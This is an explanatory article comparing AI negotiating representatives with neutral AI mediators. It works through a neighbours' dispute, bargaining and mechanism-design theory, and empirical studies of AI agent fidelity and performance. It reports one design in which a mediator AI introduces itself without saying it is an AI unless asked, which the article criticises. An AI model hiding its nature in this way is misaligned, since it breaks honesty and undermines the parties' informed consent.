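# AI representatives and neutral AI mediators for resolving disagreements among people

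## What are the two arrangements?

People who cannot settle a disagreement themselves often bring in someone else. One of them may hire a lawyer or an agent to speak for their side, or they may jointly ask a mediator to help them reach a deal. AI systems now do versions of both jobs. An AI representative speaks and bargains for only one party, called its principal. (Researchers also call the representative an advocate, delegate, proxy or surrogate.) An AI mediator is a single system that serves all the parties and helps them agree, but cannot impose an outcome.

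Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI representatives to handle supplier deals at scale, according to a June announcement from MIT Sloan (2026). AI mediation is less established. Most of the tools have so far assisted trained human mediators rather than replaced them, according to *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. Simpler software has been used in disputes for longer. Searson's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2024) reports that by 2014 eBay was handling over 90% of its 60 million yearly disputes with no human intervention.

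### One dispute, handled twice

Ana and Ben are neighbours with three quarrels. Ben plays music late at night and Ana wants quiet. The fence between their gardens needs replacing, and each wants the other to pay for it. They share one parking space, which each wants for themselves.

Suppose first that each neighbour has an AI representative. Ana talks to hers in private. She says that the music keeps her awake and that she hardly uses the parking space, and she explains what she will do if the talks fail. Ben has the same kind of conversation with his. Neither neighbour hears the other's conversation, and neither AI has access to the other's information. The two systems then exchange offers. Ana's representative works only for her and has to choose how much to reveal. It has a reason to keep quiet about parking, because if Ben's side learns that she barely cares about the space, she will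 get less in return for giving it up.

Who can accept an agreement depends on how much authority the principals gave their representatives. Ana may insist on approving any terms herself, or she may let her representative accept, without checking with her first, a deal that meets a standard she has set. In the second case, she could be bound by an agreement she has never read.

Suppose instead that one AI mediator hears both of them. It may talk to them together or in separate private talks, which mediators call caucuses. Ana tells it about the music and the parking, and Ben tells it what matters to him. The mediator can then compare the two accounts directly, which neither representative could do. But Ana has to trust it with information that would help Ben, even though it is not on her side and owes them both the same care. It may suggest terms, but only Ana and Ben can accept them.

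*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which an AI talks privately with one party, in eight phases, to prepare them for mediation. Its instructions are to ask about preferences, priorities and boundaries, and to avoid suggesting specific outcomes. A second AI checks each message before it is sent and can approve it, attach a warning or reject it. In the neutral version, the AI must also limit how much it affirms the user's beliefs. The designers tell the AI to introduce itself as a mediator without mentioning that it is an AI, but to admit this if asked, which is an odd choice for a process that depends on informed consent.

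A representative could ask Ana nearly all the same questions. The difference is what the AI does with her answers afterwards, which she can't easily see during the conversation.

### What each neighbour stands to gain

Ana and Ben each divide 100 points among the three issues according to how much they care about each one. Ana gives 60 to music, 30 to the fence and 10 to parking. Ben gives 20 to music, 30 to the fence and 50 to parking. A person who gets their way completely on an issue receives all the points they gave it, and a halfway compromise gives each person half of their own points.

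Either of them can also leave without a deal, which is called an impasse. Ana might then complain to the city about the noise, and Ben might keep parking wherever he likes. A party's walk-away value is what that party gets if there is no agreement, here 40 points for each. Negotiation teachers call the option that provides this value the party's "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA. A party does better to refuse any deal worth less than its walk-away value.

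| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Impasse | 40 | 40 |
| Split every issue evenly | 50 | 50 |
| Ana gets her way on music, Ben on parking; the fence goes one third to Ana | 70 | 70 |
| Ben gets his way on music, Ana on parking; they split the fence evenly | 25 | 35 |

Splitting every issue evenly looks fair and is better for both than no agreement, but it wastes much of what they could gain. Ana loses 30 points because there is music on half the nights, and she gets half a parking space, which is worth only 5 points to her. Ben has the opposite problem. If Ana gets all the quiet she wants and Ben gets the whole space, she has 60 points and he has 50, not counting the fence.

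The fence is different because Ana and Ben both put 30 points on it, and every point one gains there the other loses. If Ana gets a share *f* of those points, she ends with 60 + 30*f* and Ben with 80 − 30*f*. The totals are equal when *f* is one third, which means Ben pays a third of the bill, Ana pays two thirds, and each ends with 70 points. Their rise from 50 to 70 is a joint gain, an improvement for both sides that comes from trading issues they value differently. AI mediators seem to look for such trades readily. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), they suggested trade-offs far more often than human mediators did.

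The neighbours need to find the trade, which raises their combined total from 100 points to 140, and then divide what it produces. Their interests conflict over the division. If Ana wins the whole fence argument, she gets 90 points and Ben gets 50, which he might accept because it is still more than his walk-away value. A representative loyal to Ana has every reason to push for that outcome, while a mediator has none. But the mediator cannot conclude from the arithmetic that 70 each is the just answer. Equal scores are a slightly arbitrary convention, because one of Ana's points may not represent the same amount of happiness as one of Ben's.

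As the last row of the table shows, an AI that misunderstood which neighbour cared about what could propose a swap that left both worse off than an impasse. It could also get the priorities right but the walk-away values wrong. If Ben had somewhere else to park and could leave with 60, he would no longer want the even split, but he would still want a deal worth 70 to each neighbour. By contrast, Jared Curhan, who studies negotiation at MIT, pointed out in an MIT Sloan article that a side with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even when the other side treats it coldly or disrespectfully.

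Software for this kind of problem existed before chatbots. Family Winner, a system for divorcing couples that Searson describes, has each party separately enter the items in dispute and how much each item is worth to them. It then proposes a division, and if the couple rejects it, they rank the items they still contest. Ana and Ben could use it almost unchanged. The system relies on what economists call a mechanism, a fixed rule that turns what the parties report into an outcome. Searson treats Family Winner as an aid to a human mediator rather than a substitute for one, partly because researchers have found that such systems handle fairness poorly. The quality of its proposals also depends on the accuracy of the numbers people enter, and Ben might do better by misstating his.

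### Four places for an AI at the table

Curhan and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt University distinguish four positions that AI can occupy in a negotiation, which MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* summarised in September 2026. An AI in front of a party bargains for that person or organisation and makes the offers. An AI beside a party coaches someone who does their own talking. An AI behind a party supports the negotiating team, and an AI between the parties mediates. Curhan and Gratch use the positions to separate questions of authority, since an AI in front of Ana can commit her to something and an AI beside her cannot. The comparison here is mainly between representatives, which sit in front of a party, and mediators, which sit between the parties.

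An AI that only coaches one side, and never speaks to the other, can still change the outcome. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complained that cases have become harder to settle when clients consult AI. These clients arrive with unrealistic expectations and irrelevant or inaccurate case law, and they second-guess their counsel more often. These are the lawyers' own impressions, and lawyers have some stake in clients not second-guessing them. But the effect is plausible. In the neighbours' example, if a chatbot convinces Ana that her noise complaint is worth 80 points, every deal in the table will look bad to her.

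*Why AI May Be Your Best Negotiation and Mediation Coach*, an article from the University of Missouri School of Law, recommends AI for private preparation but warns against using it as a negotiator, mediator or arbitrator, because those roles call for emotional intelligence, discretion or legitimacy. If that is right, both arrangements are a mistake. Experiments can test the claim about emotional intelligence. Legitimacy is harder to assess, because people might still feel that an AI should not be producing settlements, even excellent ones.

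### The lawyer and the mediator

Both arrangements copy human roles that come with duties. A lawyer or other agent owes the client loyalty, which means pursuing the client's interests, keeping their secrets and not quietly working for the other side. A mediator owes impartiality to all parties to the dispute.

The usual statement of a mediator's duties in the United States is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which the American Bar Association issued together with the Association for Conflict Resolution and the American Arbitration Association. It revises a 1994 text, reproduced by the University of Illinois Springfield, under which the mediator helps the parties communicate, focus on their interests and look for creative solutions, so that they can reach their own agreement. This reflects the principle of self-determination, which means that the parties decide, freely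 and with understanding, whether and how to settle. The International Mediation Institute (IMI, 2024) puts the same principle first in a draft code for the mediators it certifies, followed by a duty to act "without favoritism or bias".

A dispute can involve both loyal representatives and an impartial mediator, as when lawyers and mediators work in the same room, which they often do. Under the 2005 standards, as published by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, mediators should make parties aware, where appropriate, of the importance of consulting other professionals. A mediator who sees Ana about to sign something she does not understand can suggest that she talk to a lawyer, without becoming her lawyer. AI versions can be combined in the same way, with a representative for each neighbour and a mediator between them.

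### Mediators and arbitrators

An arbitrator is a third party that decides the dispute. By contrast, the Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty on international settlement agreements, defines a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". Morris-Sharma, in a United Nations lecture on the treaty, likewise says that an arbitrator imposes a decision, whereas in mediation the parties reach the settlement themselves. If Ana and Ben had gone to arbitration, the arbitrator could have decided against Ana on the music, and she would have had to accept the decision.

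AI arbitrators exist too. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division have offered one for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties have to opt in, and they check whether the AI has understood their submissions (AAA-ICDR, 2025). A human arbitrator then reviews the result, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

In practice, helping can be hard to distinguish from deciding, because some mediators push harder than others. *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for testing AI agents in negotiations among several people, distinguishes facilitative mediation, in which the mediator asks questions and offers no opinion on the merits, from evaluative mediation, in which the mediator assesses the issues and may predict what a court would do. (A transformative mediator works mainly on how the parties treat each other.) If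 an evaluative AI tells Ana that a court would probably dismiss her complaint, it hasn't imposed a decision, but it has lowered what she expects to get by walking away, so she may accept terms she would have refused before.

In a case recounted by the Program on Negotiation, the human mediator Myer Sankary was working on a dispute over a terminated lease. The landlord wanted $550,000, and the lease's guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. When the talks reached an impasse, Sankary asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it suggested $275,000. Without revealing the number, he asked the lawyers whether their clients would accept it if the talks failed, and they agreed. The two sides then resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000.

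The Program on Negotiation concludes that the prospect of leaving the matter to a chatbot led the parties to resume negotiating. Searson presents the same case as a settlement reached without AI that happened to match ChatGPT's figure. We can't tell from a single case which reading is right. Either way, both parties had agreed in advance to accept a number that neither had seen, and while that agreement held, ChatGPT was close to being their arbitrator.

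### Disagreements about what a group should think or do

Ana and Ben have a dispute over interests. Each wants certain things and can give up some of them for others. Many disagreements are not like this. Suppose the two hundred residents of their street are arguing over whether the city should close it to cars. Some care about parking, but others think a closure would be unfair to people who cannot walk far, and offering them a better parking space would give them no reason to change their minds.

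In this case, each resident could brief a representative, and the representatives could debate or vote in the residents' place. The important measure would then be fidelity, which is how closely a representative's choices match those its principal would have made. Alternatively, a single mediator could read what all the residents think and draft a group statement that they can jointly endorse. Points are not much use for judging such a statement, so it is necessary to ask the residents whether they endorse it and to look separately at those who were initially in the minority.

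The two disputes also differ in whose agreement is needed. In the dispute with Ben, Ana can veto any proposal from him or a mediator, so her 40 points are safe. On the street closure, she has one vote in two hundred. If the others adopt a statement she rejects and the city acts on it, the closure applies to her too.

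## What can a mediator do in theory that two representatives cannot?

Economists have worked on this question since the early 1980s. In theory, a trusted mediator can achieve anything two representatives can achieve by bargaining, and in some disputes it can achieve more. But the theory assumes a lot about the mediator, and in at least one well-studied case, two bargainers with good rules do just as well without one.

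### The revelation principle

The first claim rests on an argument economists call the revelation principle. It applies to bargainers in equilibrium, where neither could expect to do better by changing only their own way of bargaining. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) sets out the reasoning for a buyer and a seller, and it also applies to Ana and Ben.

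Suppose the neighbours' two representatives are in equilibrium. Each has some way of turning its principal's private wishes into offers, bluffs and refusals. Ana's might pretend that she cares about parking. Now a mediator replaces both representatives, and Ana and Ben each tell it in confidence what they really want. The mediator works out what each representative would have done given those wishes and what deal or impasse would have resulted, then puts that outcome into effect. If the representatives are computer programs, the mediator could do this by running both in private.

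Ana has no reason to lie to this mediator. If she lied, it would bargain for her as if she had different wishes. Her representative could already have bargained that way, but in equilibrium doing so would have gained her nothing. The same is true for Ben, so both can be honest and get the same outcome their representatives would have reached.

The mediator in this argument does the bluffing for both sides, without making either side more reasonable. It could also follow other rules, and some of those may produce better outcomes than any negotiation would. The best possible mediator therefore cannot do worse than the best possible pair of representatives.

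Real mediators may not meet the argument's assumptions. Ana will not admit that she hardly uses the parking space if the mediator might change its rule once it knows, so the mediator has to commit to the rule beforehand. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) points out that the revelation principle fails without that commitment. Ana must also trust the mediator to keep her answers from Ben, and she must be able to state her wishes in a form the rule can use. The mediator must have no aims of its own, such as earning a commission or reporting a high settlement rate.

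### A limit on every mediator

Myerson and Satterthwaite are better known for showing what no mediator can do. Suppose, to fit their model, that Ana owns the parking space outright and Ben wants to buy it. Ana's cost is the lowest price she would accept, and Ben's value is the highest price he would pay. Each knows only their own figure, and each figure is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000 (the original uses a scale from 0 to 1). If the space were sold every time Ben's value was higher than Ana's cost, the average gain would be one sixth of the range, or about $167, counting cases with no sale as zero.

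Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary arrangement can achieve this without an outside subsidy. An arrangement is voluntary if each side, knowing its own figure, expects not to lose by taking part. The best voluntary rule without a subsidy yields an average gain of 9/64 of the range, or about $141, which is 84% of the full amount. Under that rule, a sale happens only if Ben's value exceeds Ana's cost by at least $250. This blocks the 44% of worthwhile sales that offer the smallest gains.

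Making both of them honest requires a subsidy. In one scheme that would do it, Ben pays the cost Ana reports, and Ana receives the value Ben reports. Ana's report affects whether there is a sale but not how much she gets, so she has no reason to inflate her cost, and Ben likewise has no reason to understate his value. But if she would sell for $300 and he would pay $500, Ben pays $300, Ana receives $500, and someone else has to provide the other $200. The average shortfall is $167, which equals the entire average gain from trading, and no smaller subsidy would be enough.

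The limit applies to every set of bargaining rules, with or without a mediator. Two representatives can also reach it. Chatterjee and Samuelson, in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), studied a procedure in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If Ben's price is at least as high as Ana's, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices. Otherwise, Ana keeps the space. In one equilibrium, Ana asks for $250 plus two thirds of her cost, and Ben offers about $83 plus two thirds of his value.

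If Ana's cost is $300, she asks for $450. If Ben's value is $600, he offers $483 and they trade at about $467. If his value is $500, he offers only $417, and they miss a sale that would have produced a gain of $200. The two formulas imply that Ana and Ben trade exactly when his value exceeds her cost by $250 or more. The sealed prices therefore do as well as the best possible mediator, and they require a third party only to open the envelopes.

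Unfortunately the same game has many other equilibria.

| How Ana and Ben trade | When a sale happens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest, with an outside subsidy | Value exceeds cost | $167 |
| Best voluntary rule, or the sealed prices above | Value exceeds cost by at least $250 | $141 |
| Sealed prices, with both treating $500 as the only price | Cost is below $500 and value above it | $125 |
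| Sealed prices, with Ana always asking $1,000 and Ben always offering nothing | Never | $0 |

The last row looks foolish, but neither neighbour can do better by changing strategy alone. If Ben always offers nothing, Ana loses nothing by asking for $1,000, and the reverse is also true. In *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1989) found infinitely many equilibria, with gains ranging from the best achievable down to zero, and called this discouraging for anyone hoping to use the procedure in practice. People seem to do better than this suggests. In eight experiments that Radner and Schotter describe in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants captured a large part of the available gains, and their prices roughly followed the straight-line formulas of the good equilibrium. A mediator could still help by telling the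 parties which equilibrium to play, though this is a smaller role than the revelation principle might suggest.

A mediator with aims of its own could easily do harm. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how a broker would behave if Ana and Ben could trade only through it and it kept the difference between what Ben paid and what Ana received. The broker would allow a sale only when Ben's value exceeded Ana's cost by at least $500. If her cost were $300 and his value $900, it would pay Ana $400, charge Ben $800 and keep $400. The average gain falls to about $83, and the broker takes half of it. Ana and Ben would do much better without the broker, by settling on a fixed price of $500.

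The 84% figure applies only to this example, and the impossibility result holds only under certain conditions. If Ana's cost could only be $100 or $400, and Ben's value only $0 or $300, a fixed price of $200 would allow every worthwhile sale. The result also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to Ana however rich she is. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk or if wealth affects their choices enough. The original model also covers only the sale of a single object for cash, whereas the neighbours have three issues to settle. Even the two-asset case in Figueroa and Skreta's *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026), which they regard as a minimal step beyond the classical models, requires three numbers to describe each party's private information.

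### What happens if Ben lies about his priorities?

The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised a procedure called Adjusted Winner for disputes with several issues and no cash. It resembles the points systems for divorcing couples but has exact rules, which NYU's *Adjusted Winner* page sets out. Each party secretly divides 100 points among the issues. Each issue first goes to whoever put more points on it, and a tied issue goes to the party who is behind. The party who is ahead then gives up issues, or fractions of them, until the two totals are equal. They start with the issue that has the lowest ratio of their own points to the other party's, because there they lose the fewest points for each point the other gains. At most one issue ends up divided.

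If both neighbours are honest, the procedure produces the deal described earlier, in which Ana gets her way on music, Ben gets the parking and each ends with 70 points.

Now suppose Ben knows how Ana will divide her points.

| | Music | Fence | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's points | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Ben's true points | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Ben's reported points | 55 | 30 | 15 |

Ana still wins the music, by 60 to 55, and Ben still wins the parking, by 15 to 10. But he now appears to have only 15 points to her 60. The fence brings him up to 45, so Ana is still ahead and has to give him part of the music. If *x* is the share she gives him, their totals are equal when 60 − 60*x* = 45 + 55*x*, so *x* is about 13%. Each of them now has 52.2 points on paper.

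Ana's true total is 52.2. Ben's is 82.6, made up of 50 for the whole parking space, 30 for the whole fence and 2.6 for 13% of the music. Because he hid how much he wanted the parking space, the procedure compensated him for a bad result that he never had.

The combined total falls from 140 to 134.8, because Ana loses 7.8 points by giving up the slice of music and Ben gains only 2.6 from it. But most of the damage is to fairness, since Ana loses almost 18 points overall and Ben gains more than 12. The neighbours could not repair this with a new deal that both would accept, because Ana has only music left to offer and she values it far more than Ben does.

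*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern in general. Under the ordinary rule for ties, the parties may never reach an equilibrium, because one of them can always gain a little by adjusting their report again. With a better rule for ties, equilibria always exist, and in them no other division would improve one party's result without harming the other's. The combined total is also at least three quarters of the best possible. An honest party always gets at least half of their own points, whatever the other party reports, and a liar does best by reporting almost the same weights as the honest party. In this dispute, Ana is therefore sure of at least 50 points, which leaves at most 83.3 for Ben, and his lie gets him nearly all of that.

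Lying is risky when Ben is not sure what Ana wants. Suppose he submits the same false report, but Ana's real weights are 50 for music, 30 for the fence and 20 for parking. Ben now wins the music, which he barely cares about, and Ana wins the parking. Because she is behind, she also gets the fence and a small share of the music. Ben ends up with 19 true points, whereas each of them would have had 65 if he had told the truth. If he is free to refuse the result, he can get 40 instead, which is still less than 65. Pacuit, Parikh and Salame conclude in *Some Results on Adjusted Winner* that honesty is the only safe policy here, though not always the best one.

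Ben's lie works only if he has a fairly accurate idea of Ana's priorities, so she has much to gain from keeping them secret. A mediator that collects both reports privately protects her. Direct bargaining may reveal her priorities, because each offer from her representative gives Ben's representative some evidence about what she wants.

The procedure can also go wrong when everyone is honest, because it assumes that half of an issue is worth half of its points. Pacuit and colleagues give the example of two people who each put all 100 points on a car that they want only at weekends. The procedure splits the car and credits each with 50 points. But if their plans clash on only half of the weekends, each can have the car 75% of the times they need it. The parking space could easily be like this, if Ana comes home in the evening and Ben works nights. They might mention their schedules in a conversation,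 but a form that asks for three numbers has no place for them.

### Why a mediator may have to hold something back

In theory, a mediator helps because it can hear things in confidence and control how much of them the other side learns. A mediator that only passes messages along adds little. In some disputes, the best mediator has to be deliberately vague.

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows this in a model with one informed party and one decision-maker. Suppose only Ana knows how badly the music affects her, on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ben considers every level equally likely. Ben decides how far to turn it down and wants the reduction to match the harm. Ana always wants 20 points more, so she is tempted to exaggerate, and Ben knows it. Both dislike large errors much more than small ones.

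Under the formulas of Goltsman and colleagues, the best mediator for this case follows this rule. Ana privately reports the harm to the mediator. If she reports less than 20, the mediator recommends a reduction of 20. If she reports more, it recommends 60, except that one time in sixteen it recommends 20. Ben is free to ignore the recommendation.

Ana's honesty depends on the random exception. Without it, Ben would infer from a recommendation of 20 that the harm was between 0 and 20. His best guess would be 10, so he would turn the music down by 10. If the real harm were just under 20, Ana would want a reduction of nearly 40. An honest report would get her 10, about 30 too little, and an exaggerated one would get her 60, only about 20 too much, so she would exaggerate. With the exception, a recommendation of 20 occasionally comes from a case of serious harm, which raises Ben's best guess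 to exactly 20. He then follows the recommendation, and Ana no longer gains by exaggerating.

Ana could not produce the same vagueness herself. If the real harm were 50, she would have to report a trivial problem one time in sixteen, and when the time came she would have no reason to do it. Blume and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mediated Talk Experiment* that a mediator helps here because it has committed to a rule for scrambling messages. They also tested such a mediator on people in a laboratory. Casella and colleagues report that the informed parties told the truth more often and that payoffs improved moderately.

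How much a mediator helps depends on how far apart the two parties' interests are. Goltsman and colleagues found that in this model, two rounds of direct conversation do as well as the best mediator if Ana wants up to 12.5 points more than Ben on this scale. If she wants over 50 points more, nothing she says is informative, with or without a mediator. A mediator beats every direct conversation of limited length only when the difference is between those values.

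Only Ana had a secret in that example. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) consider two parties who each have one. They wrote about war, but lawsuits and strikes have a similar structure. With the numbers that Casella and colleagues later used in their experiment, two sides dispute 100 points. Each is strong or weak with equal probability, and only it knows which. If they fight, 30 points are lost. A strong side that fights a weak one takes the remaining 70, and two equally matched sides get 35 each. A strong side that knows its opponent is weak will therefore refuse anything less than 70.

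A weak side has a reason to claim to be strong, and the only way to discourage this is to make the claim risky. If the sides tell each other directly how strong they are, the formulas of Hörner and colleagues imply that talks must collapse 80% of the time when both claim to be strong. Across all disputes, 80% then end peacefully.

A mediator can do better because the sides report to it in private. It recommends an even split to two weak sides. When one side is strong and the other weak, it recommends 70 to 30 for the strong side five times out of eight and an even split otherwise. When both are strong, it recommends an even split half the time and abandons the talks the other half. A strong side that is offered an even split therefore cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The chance that the opponent is weak is three in seven, so fighting would bring 50 points on average, the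 same as accepting, and in equilibrium the strong side accepts. Weak sides now lose less by admitting that they are weak, so the mediator can punish claims of strength less often, and 87.5% of disputes end peacefully. The mediator does this without lying, since both sides know the rule and it keeps from each only what the other reported.

Hörner and colleagues found that an arbitrator with the power to enforce its terms could prevent no more fights than this mediator does. But the mediator must be committed to giving up in some cases. If it kept looking for a settlement every time, claiming to be strong would carry no danger, and Hörner and colleagues conclude that it might then be no more effective than direct talks. The best rule for selling the parking space also requires a mediator to give up on some deals. If Ana reported a cost of $300 and Ben a value of $500, their reports would show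 that a deal was possible, but a mediator using that rule would have to send them home without one. That would be hard for a system designed to reach agreement whenever it can.

Whether a mediator helps also depends on what each side is hiding. In Hörner and colleagues' model, each side hides its strength, which affects what both sides would get from a fight. Fey and Ramsay, whose work they discuss, assumed instead that each side hides its own cost of fighting, and found no advantage for a confidential mediator over direct talks. By that reasoning, a confidential mediator could help the neighbours if Ana were hiding how weak her evidence for a noise complaint was, but might not if she were hiding only how much she dreaded making one.

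Casella and colleagues tested the theory with 144 people, most of them students at Columbia University and Barnard College, who negotiated both directly and through a computer mediator. The mediator followed the best rule, which everyone could see on a screen throughout, so nobody had to wonder whether it would do so. With the numbers above, 57% of weak players admitted to the mediator that they were weak, compared with 31% in direct talks, but peace was no more frequent.

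Part of the explanation is that the theory predicts the best equilibrium, but the game has others. The best one is also fragile. A strong player who is offered an even split is indifferent between accepting and fighting, and accepts only because everyone has told the truth. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, an even split is more likely to mean that the opponent is weak, so fighting becomes the better choice. Casella and colleagues found that players' departures from the ideal strategy barely lowered their own payoffs, so they had little incentive to correct them, but together these departures eliminated the mediator's advantage.

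## How well can an AI speak for one person?

In the bargaining models, Ana's representative knows exactly what she wants. A real representative has to work this out from a conversation, a form or something she has written. If it gets her wishes wrong, skillful bargaining won't correct the mistake and may only get her more of something she never cared about.

### The same words or the same outcome?

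*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI represents a person well if it leads the group to an outcome equivalent to the one the group would have reached with that person taking part. This differs from an obvious measure of fidelity, which is whether the AI writes what the person would have written.

Comparing a representative's words with the person's own can be too strict a test. Suppose Ana would have sent Ben an angry message about her lost sleep, and her representative sends a polite one with the same priorities. If the talks end in the same deal, the change of tone hasn't hurt her. The test can also be too lenient, because a small error at one step of a negotiation can grow in the next. A representative might match Ana's messages almost perfectly but once write "parking" where she would have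 written "music". The talks could then end in the swap that gives her 25 points, when she could have had 40 by walking away.

To apply the outcome standard, take a mechanism that turns what people write into an outcome, and work out the payoff each person can expect from it. Then put representatives in the place of some or all of the people and work out the payoffs again. The score is the difference between the two sets of payoffs, under whichever mechanism and way of counting payoffs makes it largest:

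max over *τ* and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(*ω*)], E[*Q*(*ω′*)] )

Here *τ* is the mechanism, *Q* gives everyone's payoffs, *ω* is the outcome with the real people, *ω′* is the outcome with the representatives, E is an average over chance, and *L* measures the difference. A score of zero means perfect representation. Jarrett and colleagues prove that an exact copy of a person always scores zero. If the mechanism ignores some feature of the messages, such as their style, many inexact copies also score zero.

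This makes fidelity depend on the setting. An AI that represents Ana well to a mediator who reads only for content might represent her badly to an opponent who takes politeness for weakness. Doing better than the person also counts as an error, so a representative that gets Ana 80 points when she would have settled for 70 is inaccurate. That standard makes sense for Jarrett and colleagues, who want to simulate group decisions so that designers can test rules before using them on people, but someone hiring an agent probably wouldn't mind the extra 10 points.

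### Learning to object as a person would

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with records of groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom looking for common ground on political questions. Members first wrote their opinions. An AI mediator then drafted a group statement, each member wrote a critique of it, and the mediator revised the statement. Members didn't see each other's opinions or critiques. The records covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 people.

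The representatives replaced people only in writing the critiques. Jarrett and colleagues trained two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model from 2022, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each took the question, the person's opinion and the draft as input and learned to predict the critique that the person had written. The training therefore rewarded imitating people's words, even though the definition is about outcomes. The tests used 462 people and 330 discussions that the models had not seen in training.

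In the main test, the mediator revised its draft using AI-written critiques in place of the real ones. Another AI model then estimated how strongly each person would agree with the result. Estimated agreement was clearly lower with critiques from untrained models than with the real ones. With critiques from trained models, it fell little or not at all, even when the models replaced every member of the group.

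In one example, a person supported a mandatory wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The large trained model's response supported the draft and included the same worry. The small trained model's response supported the draft and praised its nuance but left out the worry. The large untrained model's response expressed doubt that the tax was needed at all, which was close to the opposite of the person's view.

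The success in this example is only modestly impressive. The person introduced the worry with "as I said earlier", so it was probably already in the opinion that the model had read. Repeating a worry is easier than predicting one that a person will think of only after seeing the draft.

The mediator also made the representatives' job easier. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced just one member's critique, an AI judge found little difference between the results from good and bad representatives. The researchers suspect this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. If so, a representative can appear faithful partly because its critique has little effect, which should not reassure people with unusual views. The quality of the representatives mattered more when they replaced the whole group.

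The people being represented never judged the statements their AI representatives helped produce. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the strongest test of a representative, and that their agreement model is only a proxy for it.

### Five minutes about books

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), people let an AI make a small but real decision for them. Anthropic employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude, the company's AI model, about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then pitched each person's book on an open trading floor, where it haggled and made deals with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

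Participants also ranked ten books themselves so that Anthropic could score how well the agents represented them. Ten books make 45 pairs, and a pair matches if the agent and the person put the same book higher. After about five minutes of chat, the agent's ranking matched its person's on 61% of pairs.

Ranking the books at random would match the person's order on 50% of pairs on average, and a perfect ranking would match on 100%. A 61% match is about 27 of the 45 pairs, roughly five more than guessing would get. That is only about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect ranking, though Anthropic calls it surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is. The realistic maximum is probably somewhat below 100%, since people ranking books they have not read might not give quite the same order a week later.

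Errors of this size matter a lot when the agent has to pick one book. If the 61% applied equally to every pair, the person would prefer three or four of the other nine books to the agent's first choice. Even an agent that traded perfectly using that ranking would often get a book the person would have ranked fourth or fifth.

This helps explain Anthropic's finding that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents did not know about the participants. A market like this can fail because agents overlook swaps that both would consider improvements, but Anthropic found that these agents traded well. It can also fail when agents make all those swaps but are wrong about what their people like.

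Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did, which suggests that telling a weak agent to drive a hard bargain may not make up for its weakness. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier marketplace experiment, the intake interview asked people about their preferred negotiating style as well as their items and prices. The time spent on negotiating style may have been better spent asking people what they wanted.

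### When the AI knows exactly what its user wants

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) removes the information problem and looks at bargaining alone, using a trading game for three players. Each player holds coloured chips, and the experimenters give each player a private value for each colour. Players take turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. After nine turns, the players keep whatever value they have gained. A group's score is its total gain as a share of the largest possible gain.

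The experiment involved 243 people in 81 groups. Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could use, change or ignore. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but could not stop it. Only the Delegate is a representative in the full sense. Players chose on each turn whether to use the help, and nobody could see whether the others were using it.

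| Kind of help | Used it for at least one proposal | Would choose it for another game | Change in group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 72% | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 62% | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 65% | 19% | +0.084 |

The changes are relative to groups of people playing without AI, who averaged 0.537. Players liked the Advisor best, and several said they valued keeping control, but the Delegate was the only kind of help that seemed to improve results much. (Another 21% of players wanted no AI at all.)

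The evidence that the Delegate helped is weaker than Zhu and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they call its effect significant. If the Delegate made no difference, a gain this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. That figure rises to 10% after they correct for having tested three kinds of help. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so groups were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

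They attribute the pattern to a "human filter", in which players who could edit or ignore the AI's suggestions drifted back towards their usual habits. A Delegate did not let players do this. People tend to propose cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which leave much of the possible gain unclaimed, while the AI proposed more valuable trades. In the Advisor games, accepted trades that began with an AI suggestion produced an average combined gain of 3.2, compared with 2.7 for trades that players devised alone.

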